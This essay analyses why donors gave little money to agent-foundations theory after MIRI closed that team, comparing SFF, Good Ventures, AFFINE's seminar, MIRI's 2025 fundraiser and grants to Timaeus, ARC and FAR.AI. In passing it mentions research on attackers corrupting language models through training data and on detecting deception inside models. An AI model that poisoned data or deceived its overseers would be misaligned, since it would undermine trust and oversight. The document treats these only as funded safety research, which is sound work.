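Open Philanthropy did raise its threshold in 2024. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) that the organization would set a higher bar for grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth". He expected the opportunities left for other donors to look better as a result. He posted this on 14 June 2024, the same day that MIRI announced the end of its agent-foundations team. MIRI's leaders had been discussing the team for months, so Berger's post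 came too late to have prompted their decision, though they might have heard something privately.

The change could also have hurt theorists who never applied to Open Philanthropy. Todd named several other kinds of organisation that Good Ventures had stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. These had to look for money in the same few places as the theorists. Todd guessed that such organisations could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field, and had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to win a grant in SFF's 2024 round. A theorist could lose a grant to them even if every SFF recommender still thought as highly of agent foundations as before.

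Todd's post, which appeared six months after MIRI's team closed, suggests that former members who wanted to continue could expect little money from Good Ventures, the richest donor, whatever the reason. The post doesn't show when Good Ventures formed its view or whether it would have paid for the team in 2022.

### AFFINE's 2026 seminar

AFFINE next sought money mainly for newcomers. In early 2026 it used Manifund, a public fundraising website, to propose a month-long seminar in a Czech chateau. The ten or so most promising participants would then receive support for another 11 months of study and research. AFFINE needed $179,520 for the seminar and could use up to $1,616,120 for the whole plan. By mid-February a private donor had agreed to pay for the seminar.

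The organisers also published an estimate of how much of the project's value they could achieve with different amounts of money:

| Money raised | Share of the full value |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 6% |
| $130,000 | 9% |
| $180,000 (seminar) | 44% |
| $240,000 (small fellowship) | 70% |
| $1,616,000 (full fellowship) | 100% |

By this estimate, the first $240,000 would do about 13 times as much good per dollar as the rest. An organiser later conceded that the estimate was too optimistic about what the team could do on a very tight budget. But if it is even roughly right, a donor who fully believed in the project might still have given it only about $250,000.

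People who knew the research well were often keen on the plan, but they did not have much money. Demski was enthusiastic and wanted to take part. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, thought a lot of progress was waiting to be made in agent foundations, and expected to give $5,000 to $10,000 if the organisers could attract strong candidates. One other supporter considered giving a tenth of a fairly small income, and another would have given substantially if they had made a fortune in technology or cryptocurrency.

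Johannes Mayer objected that the proposal lacked any account of the mental skills that alignment research requires or how to teach them. He argued that people who find the real problem too vague tend to escape into studying mathematics, because there at least the next step is clear. Mateusz Bagiński, who led the project, replied that the organisers knew about this danger and would try to pass on the skills, though he expected most participants not to acquire them. The organisers also told donors that the fellows would very likely produce no clearly promising research, which left donors little to expect beyond better-educated people.

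Thirty people attended, from 28 April to 28 May. They taught one another much of the material, through an app where anyone could offer to explain a topic. The organisers wanted them to think about the whole alignment problem without worrying about results, and found this surprisingly hard to arrange. Halfway through, they told everyone to stop, because too many participants were trying to produce something that others would recognise as output.

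The organisers blamed the funding system for this habit. *AFFINE a retrospective* argued that donors and training programmes reward work that looks finished within months, so newcomers choose problems that are already clearly defined. The organisers also thought that basic theory was becoming more valuable because AI systems were getting very good at well-specified problems, which would leave progress dependent on people who could work out the right questions.

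A donor might accept all of this and still not know whether the AFFINE seminar had worked. Participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. The organisers warned against paying too much attention to these scores, and they had deliberately discouraged participants from producing anything else that a donor could assess. This left donors with even less to judge than they had with MIRI's theorems, which they had already found hard to assess.

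The fellowship needed only about $60,000 beyond the cost of the seminar to start at its smallest scale. In mid-2026 the organisers still said they would like to start it, so they had apparently not raised the money or had postponed the plan. The private donor had paid for a place where beginners could spend a month learning about the problem. AFFINE then asked for enough to pay its core team the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar, due in January. Its later fundraising is therefore weak evidence of whether donors would employ experienced theorists.

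### Why the grants were small

Some of the smaller donors did have less to give in 2024, when the former MIRI researchers needed money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $42 million in its two rounds of 2023 and just under $20 million in its main round of 2024, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also calculated what it would have recommended with a larger budget in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). Eisenstat would have received $70,000 more with another $5 million in the budget, and $130,000 more with another $10 million. The limited budget therefore reduced Eisenstat's grant, but even another $10 million would have raised it only to $233,000. The following year SFF recommended $593,000, in a round about $15 million larger. The extra money probably explains less than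 half of the increase. The rest must have come from a change in the recommenders, in their opinions, or in what Eisenstat asked for.

A shortage of money explains AFFINE's grants less well. An extra $15 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2025 round would have raised one of them by only $20,000, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which seems to include only one of AFFINE's two applications.

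The same entry suggests how much AFFINE had requested. SFF listed additions of less than $100,000 only if they came to at least a tenth of the applicant's base request, so this application's base request was probably no more than $200,000. On that estimate, SFF met at least four-fifths of the request if this was the larger application, and about two-fifths or more if it was the smaller one.

But applicants decide how much to ask for after guessing how much they can get. Three people who request two months at the minimum wage may have learned that larger requests fail. Their request doesn't show what their work is worth, or even what they need to live on for long. A modest request can therefore be a sign of donors' low confidence, even if donors grant it in full.

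The lack of an organisation probably mattered too. AFFINE's members had no shared agenda, its organisers were still looking for someone to build it up, and its own estimate for the fellowship suggested that money beyond the first $240,000 would achieve much less. A careful donor would hesitate to give such a group $1 million a year. Orthogonal is a partial counterexample, because it was new and small when SFF and Lightspeed awarded it a total of $713,000. Two years later it had one person left, according to the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The reason is not clear from the count, but a recommender who remembered the earlier grant might have been more cautious with the next young organisation.

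The remaining explanation is low confidence in the research itself. Todd's account supports this for Good Ventures. The Main Track's lack of interest in Eisenstat in 2024 and its small contribution to AFFINE in 2025 also support it. Eisenstat's second grant and the awards to Wentworth and Lorell are strong evidence against it, because a donor who considered the whole subject hopeless would not have funded any of them. The awards look more like the choices of people who believed in particular theorists and were unsure about the rest.

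These explanations can all be true, and each may apply to a different donor. Good Ventures probably stayed away because of its opinion of the work or its higher threshold for funding. SFF was short of money in 2024 but had more in 2025, when its recommenders gave generously to one researcher and moderately to a loosely organised group. Private donors paid for a seminar but seemingly not for the year of research meant to follow it.

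### Applications that nobody sees

SFF publishes the applicants it supports but not the ones it rejects, so its list of grants can't show whether few theorists wanted money or donors were turning most of them down. If three theorists applied for $150,000 each and SFF funded them all, the list would contain three grants. The list would be the same if ten had applied and SFF had funded only those three.

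SFF's rules make the missing applications harder to guess at. SFF guarantees an evaluation only to applicants who have won a Speculation Grant, a usually small award it makes before the main round. More than 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in earlier rounds had one, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Most theorists who did not win one would have dropped out before the recommenders considered them, leaving no public trace.

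The lists also omit some money that theorists received. AFFINE's private donor is known only because its organisers mentioned the gift on their fundraising page. A university or company that hired a former MIRI researcher would not appear in any grant database. The lists may also include money that nobody received, since some of the SFF awards are recommendations that Tallinn might never have paid, or pledges that depend on gifts from other people.

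Researchers who never applied for grants are the hardest to count. Demski applied but found the process a burden, and a less determined researcher might have taken a job in another field instead.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund could settle part of the question by publishing how many theorists applied and how much they requested. It already allows recommenders to publish their own estimates, provided they protect applicants' privacy and other recommenders' anonymity, so Soares and Bourgon could say how valuable they thought another dollar for their former colleagues would have been.

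## Comparison with other work the same donors could fund

Donors who declined to fund agent foundations may have distrusted MIRI, this kind of theory, or any research too slow to keep up with AI. Their other grants help show which. A donor who distrusted MIRI would also have declined to fund its other work, one who distrusted the theory would have turned it down wherever it was done, and one worried about time would have cut slow research of every kind. There are now enough grants to check these predictions roughly, although no two cases differ in only one respect.

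### MIRI without the theory

In December 2025, about a year and a half after it parted with its agent-foundations team, MIRI held its first formal fundraiser in six years, to pay for its new work on communications and policy. Its communications team of about seven people included Soares and Yudkowsky and had spent much of the year on their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its governance team had drafted an international agreement. MIRI still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research, but mentioned it only in passing.

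MIRI raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) matched the first $1.6 million of that. MIRI would not have received the matching money without those gifts. This was the largest fundraiser in MIRI's history and raised nearly six times as much as the one in autumn 2016, when agent foundations was still a large part of MIRI's research.

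In January 2026, an anonymous donor approached MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete its fundraiser, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Together with the rest of the fundraiser, these gifts came to $16.3 million, more than Open Philanthropy's four general support grants combined.

At MIRI's fundraiser, 155 returning donors provided 62 percent of the $1.8 million. They gave about $7,200 each on average, twice as much as new donors. This is strong evidence against a general distrust of MIRI, at least among the people who gave. But MIRI did not publish how many former donors stayed away, and some returning donors may have first given after it changed its strategy.

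Much had changed besides MIRI's work. Its reserves had fallen below its target, so it needed the money and asked for it openly. It had a bestselling book and a matching grant, and the public was more worried about AI. Falling cryptocurrency prices probably hurt its fundraising in late 2025.

The case for MIRI's new strategy was also simpler and less technical than the case for its research, and MIRI suggested in 2024 that this might make donors easier to attract. It is much easier to read a book and decide whether you agree that governments should halt AI development than to judge the value of a theorem. The fundraiser may therefore have succeeded because donors could easily judge the new work, rather than because they had a low opinion of the earlier theory.

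The gifts gave MIRI another chance to fund agent foundations. They should have brought its reserves to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at its planned 2026 budget of $8 million and about $10 million above its two-year reserve target. The surplus alone could have paid for the former team for roughly ten years. MIRI announced that the money would let it hire more confidently and carry out ambitious plans, but did not mention bringing back the theorists. Its leaders evidently still preferred other work even when they had plenty of money.

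### What Moskovitz's gift implies

A donor could have made both Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision on MIRI and the $10 million gift in 2026 without changing their opinions. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review criticised MIRI's research, not its efforts to explain the problem of AI safety, which are close to what the new gift pays for. The gift is therefore not necessarily an admission that Open Philanthropy had been wrong about MIRI, even though Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

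The decision-makers were also different. MIRI credits the gift to Moskovitz, without mentioning Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. MIRI gives no reason for the gift, and neither Moskovitz nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published one. In an earlier comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz asked readers to distinguish Open Philanthropy from the people who worked there, many of whom disagreed with him. So even a full explanation from Moskovitz would not show what Open Philanthropy's staff thought of MIRI in 2022, when Open Philanthropy's last general support grant to MIRI ran out.

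Moskovitz also criticised the norms of rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. He wrote that he could not control which norms the effective altruism community chose, but could control whether he fuelled them. Many agent-foundations researchers are rationalists, so a donor with this objection might avoid them for reasons unrelated to their research. However, MIRI is at least as much a part of the rationalist community, and the objection did not prevent a $10 million gift to it in 2026.

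The gift implies that by 2026 Moskovitz trusted MIRI's leaders with a large sum, more than Open Philanthropy had ever given them at once. It can't show what he thought of agent foundations, because MIRI no longer had a team working on it.

### Theory about neural networks

Good Ventures funded some abstract mathematics. In January 2025, about a month after Todd wrote that Good Ventures did not fund most agent-foundations work, it awarded $1,557,000 to Timaeus, a research group founded in 2023 with about eight staff. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how systems such as neural networks learn.

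Singular learning theory is designed for models, such as neural networks, in which a great many settings of the internal numbers can produce the same behaviour. Standard statistical theory assumes that different settings produce different behaviour. The local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, reflects how much freedom there is to change the settings without making the network worse at its task. Researchers can estimate it repeatedly during training to look for moments when the network's internal structure changes.

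Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) attributes the award to Timaeus's aim of understanding how training data and a model's design determine how the model behaves in new situations, which could have valuable applications in alignment. In a separate appeal for funds, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus proposed to apply its existing research to "immediate, real-world safety concerns", and it could already point to new measurements it had developed from the theory. MIRI could not have made the same offer for logical induction.

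The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, works on problems closer to MIRI's original agenda. Its theorists want to predict a network's behaviour from its structure, including behaviour too rare for testing to reveal. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of catching it. The group is looking for methods that are provably at least as accurate as random testing.

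This is a form of logical uncertainty, because the network's response to every input is already fixed, like the digits of π. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists $1.7 million in publicly announced funding for the center's theory work for 2023 and 2024. The money came from SFF and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Donors were thus willing to fund work on a problem much like one of MIRI's when the unfinished calculation was inside a neural network.

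The UK government's AI Security Institute also funds highly theoretical research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that five to ten people work on what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety procedure would work given enough good data, training time and network capacity. Like the results in *Inductive Coherence*, these proofs cover only the long run, but they concern procedures that AI companies might use. In one such procedure, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge the answer.

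The table compares these awards with some for agent foundations, and with funding for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that mostly runs experiments on existing AI systems. The Timaeus figures come from Good Ventures and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and the rest come from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. ARIA is the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and EA Funds runs the Long-Term Future Fund.

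| Recipient | Public awards | Listed donors | Estimated staff | Link to present-day AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $10.3 million, 2023–24 | Open Philanthropy, SFF, Future of Life Institute | 25 | Tests how existing models fail |
| Alignment Research Center (theory) | $1.7 million, 2023–24 | Future of Life Institute, SFF | 1–10 | Predicts rare behaviour of neural networks |
| Timaeus | $1.56 million, January 2025 | Good Ventures | 8 | Studies how training shapes neural networks |
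| Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | $123,000, 2023–24 | EA Funds, SFF, ARIA | 3 | Indirect: a general theory of agents that learn |
| Dovetail Research | $60,000, 2023–24 | Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | Indirect: defines terms such as "agent" mathematically |

FAR.AI received about ten times as much per person as Kosoy's agenda. Its experiments need computers as well as salaries, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The figures are not very reliable, though. The same review lists only $55,000 for Orthogonal's main project, although SFF and Lightspeed had awarded the organisation $713,000 in late 2023. If the figures for Kosoy and Dovetail are missing as much, most of the gap could disappear.

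The awards suggest that donors wanted theory to explain the AI systems people were building. Kosoy's agenda is a partial exception. It aims at a mathematical theory that covers both people and AI systems, which is about as ambitious and slow as anything MIRI attempted. ARIA paid for it only indirectly, by funding Kosoy's contribution to research on AI systems whose outputs are guaranteed to meet a formal safety specification. But by 2025, Arb Research listed the UK institute and Coefficient Giving among the agenda's funders.

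If that is right, Open Philanthropy or its successor was willing to fund at least one agent-foundations programme. Todd's account allowed for such exceptions. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and gave no amount for this one. Its lists of funders are also incomplete, since the entry covering Timaeus omits Coefficient Giving despite the $1.56 million award.

Timaeus and the Alignment Research Center had other advantages over the former MIRI researchers. Each had an organisation to receive the money, results that people could test on real networks, and a shared programme, whereas the former MIRI researchers had no common agenda. Christiano had also advised Open Philanthropy and was well known to donors.

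Dovetail and Kosoy's group both had organisations but received much less than Timaeus, so having an organisation was not enough to attract funding on that scale. They may have asked for much less. Without their applications, it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the subject and how much from the size of the groups.

### Where the researchers went

If donors or AI progress had driven people out of agent foundations, fewer people should be working in the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists MIRI's team in its "Graveyard" of inactive projects, but adds that some of the team's members continued to work on alignment elsewhere.

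A year later Arb Research named eight people under agent foundations. Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat had come from MIRI, five others had been linked to Dovetail in the previous year's review, and the eighth was Thane Ruthenis. Scott Garrabrant is listed in a neighbouring category as lead author of a paper on how minds form concepts, though he may have written some of it while still at MIRI. At least three of the five researchers on MIRI's staff page were therefore still publishing on the theory of agency or closely related subjects, although being named in a review does not mean that they had salaries.

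Other people were working on the original agenda's problems without MIRI's help. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, wrote a paper with Cole Wyeth about how such ideal agents go wrong when they are part of the world they reason about, one of the main topics in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the works that Arb Research lists under agent foundations, so the field was still producing new research after losing its largest employer.

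Staff estimates give the same impression but are too rough to confirm it. Dovetail seems to have grown from an average of two people in 2024 to five in 2025, although the two figures come from different reviews. Kosoy's agenda had three people in both years. Arb Research gives a range of one to ten for most of the other theoretical agendas. Its estimates for eight agendas closely related to agent foundations add up to between 14 and 73 people, and Demski, Eisenstat and John Wentworth each appear under more than one heading. Five people could leave or join without changing these figures noticeably. There is no estimate for agent foundations itself.

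*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* can't show how an organisation's staffing changed over time, because it uses one staff figure for every year of the organisation's existence. It estimates that MIRI had ten agent-foundations researchers every year from 2000 to 2024, although MIRI did not publish its agenda until 2014. The author acknowledged in the comments that this method makes the estimates for earlier years too high.

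On the available evidence, most of the researchers who can be traced lost the employer they had shared but stayed in the field. This counts against the idea that the researchers had given up. It is weaker evidence about donors, because determined researchers may continue on savings, small grants or part-time work for a year or two after their funding falls.

The effect on newcomers could be larger. Someone starting a career in AI safety in 2025 could join the 50 to 100 people who, according to Arb Research, were learning to detect concepts such as deception inside language models. Several well-funded groups were hiring for that work. If few young people can find a paid post in agent foundations, the field could keep nearly all its experienced researchers for now and still decline as they move on or retire.

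### One forecast, different conclusions

Open Philanthropy's advisers and MIRI's leaders both thought that fast AI progress made the theory less likely to help, and this belief could have discouraged each group independently. MIRI's leaders responded by campaigning for a halt to AI development, while donors put much more money into experiments on existing models. FAR.AI, which studies questions such as how attackers can corrupt a language model through its training data, had $10.3 million in announced funding for 2023 and 2024 together. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, with Coefficient Giving and SFF among its main supporters. These commitments may cover several years, so they are not directly comparable with a yearly budget.

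People who agree on when advanced AI will arrive can still disagree about what to fund, largely because they disagree about whether lessons from present-day models will apply to much more capable ones. If the lessons will apply, rapid progress makes experiments more valuable, because researchers can study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. If they won't, rapid progress leaves too little time for either experiments or theory, and stopping that progress looks like the only good option.

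Researchers working on the High-Actuation Spaces agenda argue that current methods for reading and steering neural networks depend on how those networks are built, and might fail if later AI systems run on something quite different, such as hardware modelled on the brain. A general theory of agents would still apply. Arb Research describes the goal of agent foundations as an understanding of agents that is "substrate independent", meaning that it holds whatever the agent is made of. AFFINE's organisers think that AI progress has made basic theory more valuable.

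This argument's weakness is that a theory meant to cover every possible agent is hard to test on any particular one. The argument also appeals mainly to donors who expect a change in how people build AI. A donor who thinks the first dangerous systems will be larger versions of today's language models has little reason to fund a theory in case AI is designed differently, especially if the theory might take 20 years to develop.

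Lack of time is probably not the whole explanation, because the Alignment Research Center and Kosoy's agenda, which are also slow theory, kept their funding. SFF also gave agent foundations about the same share of its money in 2025 as in 2023, although AI systems improved greatly in between. The awards from Good Ventures fit a weaker version of the explanation, in which deep learning made donors prefer theory about neural networks but did not turn them against theory in general.

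Open Philanthropy's advisers expressed their doubts in 2016, MIRI's leaders lost hope in agent foundations by 2022, and Good Ventures raised its threshold for funding in 2024. All three could still have been reacting to AI progress, because it was gradual and they may have paid attention to different advances.

MIRI's leaders could also have influenced donors directly. Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay appeared just as Open Philanthropy's last grant to MIRI was running out. Donors who took the essay seriously had a reason to stop funding MIRI's research, even if they had no view of their own on how fast AI was advancing.
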